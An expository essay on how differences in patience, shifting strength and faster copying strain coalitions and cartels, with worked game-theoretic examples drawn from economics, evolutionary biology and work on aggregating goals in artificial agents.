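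Unequal saving would probably change an agreement's terms without breaking it. Suppose the two members with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95 start out equally rich, each could secure a share equal to its share of their combined wealth, and a break would destroy a tenth of the total. In the first period, the impatient member's share falls from 0.5 to 0.492. To stay, it needs a payment of 0.58, which the patient member can afford. The impatient member stays throughout, but its terms worsen as the payment it needs falls to about 0.42 after 22 periods and 0.06 after 100.

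The agreement survives because savings change the balance slowly and because the declining member is the impatient one, which early payments can satisfy. An agreement is in more danger when a patient member falls behind quickly, for instance because an impatient rival makes a valuable discovery or can copy itself.

### Adjusting the terms as strength shifts

If strength changes slowly, the members can keep renegotiating. Suppose the fall from 0.6 to 0.4 takes ten periods instead of one, with f at 0.1 and δ at 0.9 as before. The declining member then needs a share of 0.70 in the first period and 0.54 in the last, and the other member can concede both. If they instead fixed the division permanently at 0.6 and 0.4, the rising member would eventually leave. It could get more than 0.4 by breaking away once its rival's strength fell below about 0.56, in the third period.

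Renegotiating more often does not help if strength changes too fast. Suppose a period is a year and the whole fall from 0.6 to 0.4 happens within it. Even if the members met ten times during the year, and the rising member gave up everything until the year ended and all later savings from avoiding a break, staying would be worth only 5.14 to the declining member, compared with 5.4 for leaving.

The members could also try to slow the shift or make it matter less. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) compares two costly ways for states to do this. The declining state can harass the rising one to hold back its growth, or the states can keep up trade barriers, which do not affect the shift but leave less to divide. The paper finds that the barriers may weaken the declining state's motive to attack, though both states lose the benefits of trade.

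### Dividing the sources of strength

Members can divide the assets that make them strong as well as the income. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack. He interprets "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to allow others compensating gains, as an example of this.

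In the example with a fall from 0.6 to 0.4, the rising member would have to transfer enough to keep the other member's share at about 0.54. This is in the rising member's own interest because, even if it also gave up everything in the first period, it would average about 0.46 per period, compared with 0.36 if the other member broke away.

Some sources of strength, such as skills or a faster rate of invention, are hard to hand over. If the imbalance comes from different savings habits, a transfer restores the balance only temporarily. Two members with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95 who divide their assets equally will be back at a ratio of two to one after about 22 periods. To stay even, they would have to repeat the transfer regularly, and the patient member might refuse once it was stronger.

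A transfer can also create the problem it is meant to solve. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon found that fear of later demands leads to war in such cases only if states cannot make the transfer in small enough steps. Powell gives the example of a mountain pass that changes the military balance all at once. The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on who has the bargaining power. If the state making the concession has the bargaining power and war destroys a tenth of the value at stake, that state's chance of winning must drop by at least 0.11 to ensure war between very patient states.

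### Guarantees that outlast the shift

An outside guarantor could hold the rising member to its promise if the guarantor were still strong enough and willing to act after the shift. Powell compares this with binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit but does little good if the loser can ignore the ruling. If a binding contract is available, the declining member has no reason to leave early.

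The declining member could also solve the problem if it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting the other side's higher demands. Its bargaining position would then not weaken, and it would have no need to attack now. But in Fearon's model, once the other side has grown, fighting would leave the declining member worse off than conceding, so its threat to fight is not credible without some means of commitment.

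Without a guarantor, members may have to protect their own positions, and the cost can break the agreement. In another of Powell's models, states must keep spending on defence to deter an attack. If a war would destroy 10% of the total but the two states together spend 12% on deterrence, at least one very patient state prefers to fight, since the winner no longer has to arm against its rival. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which US President Dwight Eisenhower feared that paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union would lead the United States to either war or "some form of dictatorial government".

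## The case that faster copying rewards defection

When the members of a coalition reproduce, as organisms do and programs can, an agreement can fail without anyone deciding to break it. Members who skimp on their duties can use the resources they save to reproduce faster, and in time their descendants outnumber everyone else's.

### How a small growth advantage spreads

Suppose cooperators contribute to the coalition's joint upkeep and so grow at a continuous rate of 10% a period, while defectors contribute nothing and grow at 12%. If defectors start as 1% of the coalition, cooperators outnumber them 99 to 1. That ratio shrinks at a rate of 2% a period, so the two groups are equal in size after ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 periods. After another 230, defectors make up 99% of the coalition.

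Discount factors don't appear in this calculation, so a cooperator with a discount factor of 0.99 falls behind defectors as fast as one with 0.5, as long as both keep cooperating.

At 10% a period, the cooperators would grow almost ten-billionfold in 230 periods, so the coalition would run out of room long before then. Crowding need not stop the defectors, however. If it lowers both groups' growth rates by the same number of percentage points, the defectors still grow two points faster and take over on the same schedule.

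The takeover also makes the whole coalition grow more slowly. Suppose growth is 4% per period without upkeep, and upkeep adds 8 points for everyone if all members contribute, and proportionately less if fewer do. Contributing lowers a member's own growth by 2 points. A coalition of cooperators then grows by 10%, and one of defectors by 4%. If the two types lived in separate coalitions, cooperators who started as 1% of the total would catch up in about 77 periods. Defectors win only where they share in upkeep that others provide.

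If the coalition cannot keep defectors out, it can police them. Policing stops defectors from spreading if it lowers their growth rate by more than two percentage points, for instance through fines or by expelling more than 2% of them each period. If policing also lowers the cooperators' growth rate by half a point, it has to lower the defectors' rate by more than 2.5 points.

Punishment also has to start early if cooperators impose it. Suppose the penalty for defecting is 4 points multiplied by the cooperators' share of the coalition. When defectors are 1% of members, they lose almost 4 points and their share shrinks. Once they are more than half, they lose less than 2 points and their share keeps growing.

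Even effective policing may never eliminate defectors. If one cooperator in 10,000 turns into a defector each period, perhaps through a copying error, and policing keeps defectors' growth rate one percentage point below that of cooperators, defectors' share of the population settles at about 1%.

### When copying is itself a defection

Whether copying breaks an agreement depends on how the members divide the benefits. Suppose two members have 100 copies each and receive shares in proportion to their number of copies. If one of them doubles to 200 copies, its share rises from one half to two thirds. If the members had instead fixed equal shares when they made the agreement, its share would stay at one half.

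The table shows what each member earns per period under the head-count rule if the total benefit is 600 and each copy costs 0.5 to run.

| | Other keeps 100 copies | Other doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 100 copies | 250 | 150 |
| Doubles | 300 | 200 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each member earns more by doubling its copies, whether or not the other does, but if both double, they again divide the benefit equally and pay for twice as many copies. Under grim trigger, an agreement not to copy requires a discount factor of at least (300 − 250)/(300 − 200) = 0.5. If the members could choose any number of copies, each would keep adding copies until it had 300, and each would earn 150.

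With fixed shares, a member that doubles earns 200 instead of 250, so even an impatient member has no reason to double. But a head-count rule is harmless if each copy produces as much as it receives. If every copy adds 3 to the total benefit, a member that doubles gains only what its new copies produce, and the other member still earns 250.

The same reasoning applies to cartels. If firms divide sales in proportion to capacity, as in Bos and Harrington's model, each has a reason to build plants it doesn't need.

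Fixed shares do not remove every motive for copying. A member with more copies may have more bargaining power and, like the rising members in the previous section, a reason to leave if its share stays the same.

### A gene that takes more than its share

Sexual reproduction normally follows a fixed-share rule, in which each chromosome of a pair goes into about half of an animal's sperm or eggs. Some genes distort this process in their own favour. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Dox, a gene on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* that distorts sperm production. Nmy, a gene on another chromosome, suppresses Dox.

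Fathers pass their X chromosome only to daughters. Suppose a distorting gene gets its X into 90% of a male fly's sperm instead of half, and that he has as many offspring as other males. While the gene is rare, it then multiplies by about 1.23 per generation, so it becomes ten times as common in about eleven generations without helping the fly at all.

If every male carried the gene, there would be nine daughters for every son, so each son would father, on average, nine times as many offspring as each daughter bore. A father with a suppressor would have five sons and five daughters instead of one son and nine daughters. This would give him about 2.8 times as many grandchildren, so the suppressor would spread.

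In the coalition above, policing was a burden that each cooperator might prefer to leave to the others. In this example, the suppressor spreads because of its policing, so the population needs no further arrangement to keep the policing going.

Suppression may not last, because a new version of the distorting gene may escape it and so favour a new suppressor. According to Veller and colleagues, Dox and Nmy both show genetic evidence of rapid evolution, as expected from such an arms race. In their model of two populations with opposed interests, the one that evolves faster does better in the long run, whether its speed comes from shorter generations, more mutations, more members or stronger selection.

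Policing also occurs between species. *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation* describes fig trees and legumes as hosts that sanction uncooperative wasps and nitrogen-fixing bacteria, respectively.

### Colonists selected for speed

Policing is much harder when defectors can move out of reach. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled civilisations that spread between the stars. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star system, use its resources to grow, and then launch "seeds" towards new oases. The model makes four main assumptions:

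- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive takes them.
- Colonists differ in what they value, or their values can change.
- Each colony can act on its own values.
- The process goes on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. On average, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis there survives to colonise another. If more survived, some colonists could give up some growth to move faster, and they would pull ahead until no surplus was left. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

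Selection in this model also gives colonists "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but makes them discount returns that fall behind it. Their patience would not help them keep an agreement to slow down, because they could not easily punish anyone who broke it. Hanson wrote in a 1998 email exchange that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, who was arguing for enforcement, replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

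Dai also suggested that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay largely untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

*Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, raises another objection. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. In the paper's own model, seeds travel much further and settlement takes few generations, so competition may lead to different strategies.

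Colonists who want something other than speed could also race now and spend on what they value after the oases are taken. If they were patient enough to wait, they would fall only slightly behind, but their descendants would have to keep the original goals through many generations of selection.

Slower colonists might also find a place behind the first wave, which leaves resources that support only slow growth. A second wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached about half the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance. Hanson thinks that neglecting such later waves may be the paper's most serious omission. He also left out coordination between colonies and gradual changes in their preferences.

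### Central control as a remedy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more drastic remedy in his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He argued that unchecked evolution could gradually eliminate the kinds of beings people care about, even if it kept producing complex and intelligent ones. This would happen if leisure, play and other things people value did not help their descendants compete, and rivals who gave up those things could multiply freely.

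Bostrom thought the only possible remedy under those conditions was a globally coordinated policy to change which kinds of agents reproduce most successfully. He thought this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship. To sustain cooperation in the coalition above, a singleton would only have to tax defectors by more than two points of growth, or subsidise cooperators by as much.

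Bostrom's argument depends on the assumption that the traits people value are a handicap in competition. If playful or sociable agents also worked better or found more allies, selection would not remove them. His remedy, a singleton, would also have to be in place before defectors were too numerous or too far away to control. If it favoured the wrong traits, or served only those who ran it, no rival could correct it.

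It is also unclear whether such an agency could arise. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biology offers little precedent, because genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete with little coordination.

### When the slower partner gains more

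Faster evolution can be a disadvantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in a mutualism, where two species benefit each other, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Faster evolution here means that behaviour within a species changes faster, not that the species becomes more numerous. The name refers to the Red Queen effect, in which a species must keep evolving to hold its place against a rival.

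In the model, members of each species play either "generous" or "selfish" against members of the other species. The table gives a player's payoffs as *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) restates them.

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

The best reply to a selfish partner is to be generous, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Being selfish earns more than being generous only if more than two thirds of the other species are generous. Within each species, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads until every member of one species is selfish and gets 2, and every member of the other is generous and gets 1. If both species evolve at the same speed, each ends up as the selfish one from half of all starting points.

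Suppose one species evolves eight times more slowly than the other. If half of each species is generous at the start, generosity is initially the better strategy in both. The faster species becomes generous first, which soon makes selfishness the better strategy in the slower species, so the slower species gets the better role. If 80% of each species is generous at the start, selfishness is initially the better strategy in both, and the faster species gets the better role because it becomes selfish first.

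Because the threshold is two thirds, more starting points resemble the first case than the second. In the extreme case, where the slower species hardly changes before the faster one settles, the slower species gets the better role from two thirds of all starting points.

In a book chapter on the same effect, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution "ties the hands" of a species, which lets it commit to threats. The faster species adapts to a partner that will not change soon.

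The result depends on the payoffs. If two generous partners got less than 1 each instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall below one half and the faster species would have the advantage. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) find in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also shift the advantage from one species to the other.

Group size also affects which species gets the better role. Gokhale and Traulsen modeled 20 individuals interacting at once, where one generous player is enough to produce the benefit for everyone. Selfishness is then the better strategy once about 6% of the other species are generous, and the faster species gets the better role from most starting points.

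The advantage may also reverse over time. Veller and colleagues added random mutations and finite populations, which occasionally let two species switch their division of roles. With the payoffs in the table, they found that a species under weaker selection, which therefore evolves more slowly, does better at first but worse in the long run, because it more easily drifts out of the arrangement that favours it. Differences in generation time, which come closest to differences in copying speed, had almost no long-run effect. With 50 individuals in each population, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations under strong selection, the long run may be too distant to matter.

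There is little evidence on how often the Red King effect occurs in nature. Yale Scientific reports that Rubin's team compared the DNA of closely related ant species and found that the mutualists had evolved faster than the others. This counts against the idea that mutualism generally slows evolution, but the comparison did not measure which partner got more from the relationship.

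## The case that commitment or a shared goal removes the problem

A member that cannot defect, or does not want to, keeps an agreement whatever its discount factor. In the original prisoner's dilemma, players with discount factors below 0.5 could not cooperate in every period. A contract that makes defection impossible would give each of them 3 per period instead of 1, so even a player with a discount factor of 0 would sign it.

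Commitment removes the temptation to cheat, but patience still affects which contracts members will accept. Suppose each member has to pay 10 now and then gets 3 in every later period. Those returns are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) to a member with discount factor δ, so only members whose δ is at least 10/13, or about 0.77, will join.

### How weights settle disputes

Members who want different things may not be able to foresee every choice that a contract should cover. They could instead hand their decisions to a single agent and fix the weight it gives each member. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports this approach. If the members and the agent all rank gambles consistently, and the agent is indifferent whenever all the members are, then the agent must maximise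 a weighted sum of the members' payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a merged agent would choose both players' moves to maximize a weighted sum of their payoffs, with weight w on player 1 and 1 − w on player 2. Mutual cooperation scores 3. If only player 1 defects, the score is 5w, and if only player 2 defects, it is 5(1 − w). The agent makes both cooperate when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, it has player 1 defect and player 2 cooperate, which leaves player 2 with 0. Player 2 would refuse such weights because it could get 1 without the merger.

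The players can also keep control of their own moves and adopt the equally weighted sum of their payoffs as their goal. Each player then scores 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting if the other cooperates, and 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other defects. Neither wants to defect, so they need no threat of punishment.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies how two parties could bargain over the policy of a machine that acts for both. He points out that efficiency alone does not determine the weight each party's interests receive, because a machine that serves only one party is also efficient. Each party must also get at least what it could expect without an agreement. Even agreed weights may not settle the outcome. If two parties share a prize and care only about the size of their shares, every division scores the same under equal weights. Critch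 suggests adjusting the payoffs slightly so that one division scores highest.

### Why a merged agent may change its mind

Unequal patience causes a problem for a merged agent even though nobody can defect. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two members with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Both members receive the same payoff in each period, as they might from a road they own together. The agent values a payoff of 1 at (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70, if it arrives in period 1, at 0.53 in period 2 and at 0.427 in period 3. Dividing each value by the one before gives one-period group discount factors of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81, which rise towards 0.9 because only the patient member cares much about distant payoffs.

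Now the agent has to choose between 10 in period 1 and 13.5 in period 2. Today, the first is worth 7.0 and the second 7.155, so it plans to wait. If it goes back to equal weights when period 1 arrives, it compares 10 with 0.7 × 13.5, or 9.45, and takes the 10. Neither member has changed its preference. The impatient one wanted the 10 from the start, and the patient one wanted the 13.5.

The group discount rate also falls for more distant payoffs when members can divide what they receive. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show that the group's rate is then a weighted mean of the members' own rates, with more weight on members who tolerate larger swings in consumption. An efficient group lets its impatient members consume more early on and its patient members consume more later. If people tolerate larger swings as they consume more, which is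 a common assumption, the patient members' rates therefore count for more at longer horizons. In one example, where the members have rates of 20% and 5% and barely mind swings in consumption, the group's rate is about 18% for payoffs eight years away and 6% for payoffs eleven years away. Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that members can commit at the start to the whole consumption plan.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, consider groups whose members share a stream of payoffs but discount it differently. They argue that combining the members' preferences in a different way would not solve the problem, because any rule that respects unanimous preferences and does not simply follow one member must be time inconsistent. Weighted sums produce a present bias, meaning that the group is less patient about immediate choices than about the same choices further off.

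The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), also shows that voting can lead to cycles. The example in the table shows what each plan is worth today to three members whose discount factors are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Plan | Member with 0.3 | Member with 0.6 | Member with 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 120 in period 1 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| B: 195 in period 2 | 18 | 70.2 | 158 |
| C: 34 now and 100 in period 2 | 43 | 70 | 115 |

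In a group of three, one majority prefers plan A to plan B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Whichever plan the group adopts, two members would vote to replace it.

### Keeping the original weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, dispute the claim that groups must be time-inconsistent. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes a separate requirement that the group evaluate the future the same way at every date. A group that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities can stick to its plans without meeting that requirement if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor after every period.

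For the pair with 0.5 and 0.9, the impatient member's weight falls from 50% to 36% after one period, 24% after two, 5% after five and 0.3% after ten. In period 1, the agent therefore values the 13.5 at 10.2 and waits for it, as planned. *Collective intertemporal choice*, which models shared resources and public goods, finds that planners achieve the best possible outcome if they are consistent in this sense, but not if they evaluate the future the same way at every date.

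The disagreement also affects how to read Jackson and Yariv's (2014) *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, in which subjects chose payoffs for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects made only one-off choices. Testing whether they would abandon a plan would have required asking them again after a period had passed.

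Pitis reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents. Designers usually give these agents Markovian rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Pitis shows that such rewards cannot work in general for an agent that serves goals with different discount factors, if it must weigh the goals consistently and stick to its plans. When a future choice affects only one goal, the agent has to discount that choice with that goal's discount factor. A single discount factor can do this for two goals only if their discount factors are equal.

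In Pitis's example, an agent can work or play in each period. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. With equal weights, working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, the most of any plan, so the agent plays. In the next period, it faces the same choice with the same weights and plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of these plans.

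The remedy is to let the rewards depend on the past. Pitis's agent stores one extra number, a weight, for each goal and updates it every period using the goal's discount factor, so it doesn't have to remember its whole history. After the agent plays once, the weights are 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Working from then on scores 2.70 and playing once more scores 2.68, so the agent starts working.

### When members disagree about the facts

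Members' weights may also have to change because the members hold different beliefs. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, half a cake is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice everything when it sees red and Bob everything when it sees green, each expects 27. Both prefer the second policy, but a robot with fixed weights can't follow it. Whatever colour it sees, it gives the whole cake to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, cuts it in half if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3.

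Critch proves that an efficient machine must shift priority towards the member whose beliefs better predict what it observes. It multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the machine sees red, the weights become 90% and 10%, and Alice gets the cake. The policy amounts to a bet that both accepted because each expected to win.

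The shift can be large even when beliefs differ only slightly. If one member assigns a probability of 0.6 to each period's outcome and the other assigns 0.5, the ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1.2 per period and reaches about 38 to 1 after 20 periods. When members also differ in patience, the two effects multiply. To keep its relative weight, a member with a discount factor of 0.5 would have to assign each observation 1.8 times the probability that a partner with a discount factor of 0.9 does.

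Critch's result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs or exaggerating what they could get without an agreement.

### Programs that can read each other

Members may be able to commit without a court or a merger if programs act for them and each program can read the other's code. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It works even if the players meet only once, so their discount factors don't matter.

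Requiring identical code makes the agreement fragile, since one extra space would end it. A program could instead run the other to see what it would do, then copy its move. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither finishes. Each program can avoid this by cooperating with a small probability, say 10%, without running the other. The chain of simulations then ends after ten steps on average, and two such programs always cooperate. Against one of them, a program that always defects averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.4, which is much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

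These arrangements require each player to see the code that will actually run, not a copy prepared for inspection. No one may change a program after the other player has read it, or override its decision. The players also have to choose compatible programs, and they may fail to, because two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

If owners can replace their programs between periods, each commitment lasts only one period. This can still sustain steady cooperation as long as the other program can read the new code before it moves, since a player who switches to defection is punished at once. But it can't secure a loan, because a borrower who has already received its early payoffs can submit a new program when repayment is due, and the lender's program can only stop cooperating from then on.

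### How long the commitment has to last

A merged agent faces the same difficulty after it has served the impatient member first. In the earlier example, players with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 shared a prize. An agent that gives equal weight to their average payoffs would choose the same plan as before, with the first three prizes going to the impatient player and the rest to the patient one. But if the agent returned to equal weights in every period, it would always find it best to serve the impatient player now and the patient one later, so the patient player would never receive a prize.

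The next table shows what each player averages if the agent returns to the original weights at regular intervals.

| Periods between resets | Impatient player's average | Patient player's average |
|---|---|---|
| No resets | 0.875 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| 3 or fewer | 1 | 0 |

With fewer than eight periods between resets, the patient player does worse than under an equal split of every prize, so it should refuse to merge unless it expects the weights to last at least eight periods. At the start, the impatient player gains almost nothing from the prospect of resets every ten or twenty periods, because it hardly values payoffs so far away. Once it has had its three prizes, however, an immediate reset would raise its average from 0 to 0.875. The commitment has to hold against this incentive until the patient player has recovered what it gave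 up.

Pitis acknowledges a drawback of such lasting commitment: the first period's preferences override those of all later periods. As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually forgets old adjustments because each new weight mixes the adjusted weight with the original one. In a version of the work and play example where the agent's tastes change over time, putting 98% on the adjusted weight preserves almost all the value of the first period's best plan (3.198 out of 3.200) and still lets the new tastes eventually prevail.

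The compromise is riskier for two members who share a prize. With a group discount factor of 0.9 and 95% on the adjusted weight, the impatient player takes four prizes instead of three before the patient player gets one. With 90% or less on the adjusted weight, the impatient player's weight never falls far enough for the patient player to get any.

Whether a group should keep its original weights depends partly on whether its members stay the same. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and receive equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. If a planner reset the weights ten years later, it would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share. They also cite a study by Adams and others, in which the results on household spending are often consistent with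 weights that shift towards the more patient member.

In their other example, a country finds an oil deposit that will last for generations. The people alive at each date decide how much to extract, and Millner and Heal think it more realistic that each generation will apply its own weights afresh. A coalition whose members change over time, such as one between governments, is closer to this case. The officials who have to repay an old concession may not have benefited from it, and those promised repayment may no longer be there to insist on it.

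## Whether members can know each other's patience

How much members need to know about each other's patience depends on the agreement. If two firms split a market equally, they only need to know that both discount factors (δ) are at least 0.5. If they base the shares on each firm's minimum, 1 − δ, they need at least a rough value for each δ. This weakens the case for shifting shares, because no firm can observe another's discount factor, and each may gain by misstating its own.

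### Two ways to gain from a false claim

As in the earlier example, a firm with a discount factor of 0.6 can get 70% of the market by pretending its discount factor is 0.3. If its partner's discount factor is 0.8 and both are honest, it gets only half. The lie raises the value of its share from 1.25 to 1.75.

The partner can't expose this lie by changing the timing of payments. A plan that keeps a firm with a discount factor of 0.3 in the agreement must give it an average of at least 70% of the market from every date onwards. The same plan is worth an average of at least 70% to a more patient firm too, by the argument Dasgupta and Ghosh used for borrowers. The firm with a discount factor of 0.6 therefore always prefers the plan meant for an impatient firm to an equal split.

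A firm that is too impatient for any honest agreement can profit from the opposite lie, pretending to be more patient than it is. Two firms with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.6 cannot collude, because the average is below 0.5, so they earn nothing. But if the impatient firm convinces its partner that its discount factor is also 0.6, the partner will accept an equal split. The impatient firm can then undercut the partner in the first period and take the whole market for that period.

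### What each must believe about the other's beliefs

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) examines when two players cooperate if each knows only its own discount factor. The main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma like the one at the start, except that defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. If the players knew each other's discount factors, grim trigger would sustain cooperation whenever both factors were at least 1/3.

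In this model, each player either plays grim trigger or defects forever. The first period reveals which of these the other has chosen, so only the first move is a gamble. A player who cooperates loses 1 if the other defects. If the other cooperates, the player does better than by defecting, by (3δ − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. Let q be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

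q ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| Player's discount factor | Lowest q at which it cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

A more patient player needs less confidence because it has more to gain from lasting cooperation.

A player can be sure that its partner is patient and still expect it to defect, because even a patient partner may defect if it doubts the player's patience. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.4. Player 1 knows this, but player 2 thinks there is a 50% chance that player 1's discount factor is only 0.25. Player 2 would need to be 75% confident in player 1 to cooperate, so it defects. If player 1 knows about these doubts, it expects the defection and defects too. If player 2's discount factor were 0.75, it would need only 17% confidence and could cooperate despite its doubts.

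Player 1 must also consider what player 2 thinks about player 1's beliefs, and so on without end. Maor proves that the players' beliefs about the first move capture this whole chain. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair of such strategies is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, players cooperate only if their discount factor is at least 1/3 and they assign at least the required probability to the other cooperating. Second, players who are patient enough but defect assign no more than that probability to the other cooperating.

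The same information about patience can support different outcomes, depending on what players expect of each other. In one of Maor's examples, each player's discount factor is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If everyone expects players with 0.5 or 0.75 to cooperate, a player with 0.5 has a 2/3 chance of a cooperative partner, which is more than the 1/2 it needs to cooperate. If everyone expects only players with 0.75 to cooperate, the chance falls to 1/3, and the player with 0.5 defects.

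### Why close estimates may not be enough

Doubt about the other player's patience can also stop fairly patient players from cooperating. Suppose each player thinks the other's discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it is at least 1/3 is then 2/3. But a 2/3 chance that the other player will cooperate makes cooperation worthwhile only for players with discount factors of at least 3/7, or 0.43. If only those players cooperate, the chance falls to 4/7, which raises the cutoff to 7/15, or 0.47. The cutoff keeps rising towards 0.5 as this reasoning is repeated. Both players meet a cutoff of 0.5 in 25% of pairs, compared with 44% for a cutoff of 1/3.

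Better estimates of each other's patience do not necessarily lower the cutoff for cooperation. Maor finds that it is still 0.5 when players know their discount factors are very close, if each thinks the other is equally likely to be more or less patient. Suppose players cooperated at discount factors of 0.4 or higher. A player at exactly 0.4 would see a 50% chance that its partner was above the cutoff, but it would need a 75% chance to cooperate, so it would defect. The same reasoning rules out every cutoff below 0.5, however close the two discount factors are.

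For example, suppose players A and B know that their discount factors differ by less than 0.01. If A's is 0.45, A knows that B's is above 0.44, and knows that B knows A's is above 0.43. Each step lowers the bound by 0.01, so after twelve steps it is below 1/3. Both players are patient enough and both know it, but this is not common knowledge, which would require that both know that both know it, and so on without end.

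Cooperation is easier to sustain when players share information about each other's patience than when each has only a private estimate. Maor considers games with two actions where, in most cases, each player is almost sure of the true discount factors, almost sure that the other is too, and so on. Maor finds that these players can cooperate in nearly all the cases where full information would allow it, provided they ignore very small gains from deviating. Two firms might form such shared beliefs from a credit rating they have both read, but perhaps not from private estimates of the same accuracy.

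Uncertainty is harder to overcome in larger groups. Maor shows that cooperation can hold if each cooperating member is confident enough that all the others will cooperate. Maor's conditions do not determine what happens when a member is too unsure of the others to cooperate but is not confident that they will all defect.

### When patience is easy to fake

Partners could reduce the risk by starting small. *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2022) cites work by Watson in which partners first make a small investment to learn about each other's patience. If the first period of Maor's game had a tenth of the usual stakes, a player with a discount factor of 0.4 would need to be only 7.5% confident of having a lasting partner, instead of 75%.

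An impatient player also loses little by pretending to be patient in a small test. Against a cooperative partner, a player with a discount factor of 0.25 would lose only 0.1 by cooperating in the first period, and would gain 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 by cheating in the second. At full stakes, the player would lose 1 by cooperating first, which is more than the later gain, so pretending would not be worthwhile.

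Parilina and Tampieri show how changing market conditions create the same problem. In their model, a market switches at random between ordinary periods and periods when cheating is more tempting, such as booms. In their numerical example, 30% of periods are booms. Each firm gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both compete. A firm that cheats a cooperative partner gets 1.4 in an ordinary period or 2 in a boom, and the partner loses 0.3. This gives three classes of firm:

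- Patient firms, with discount factors of at least 0.5, can collude in every period.
- Mildly patient firms, with discount factors between about 0.36 and 0.5, can collude in ordinary periods but would cheat in a boom.
- Impatient firms, with lower discount factors, always compete.

If both firms are at least mildly patient, they can also agree to collude only in ordinary periods and compete in booms.

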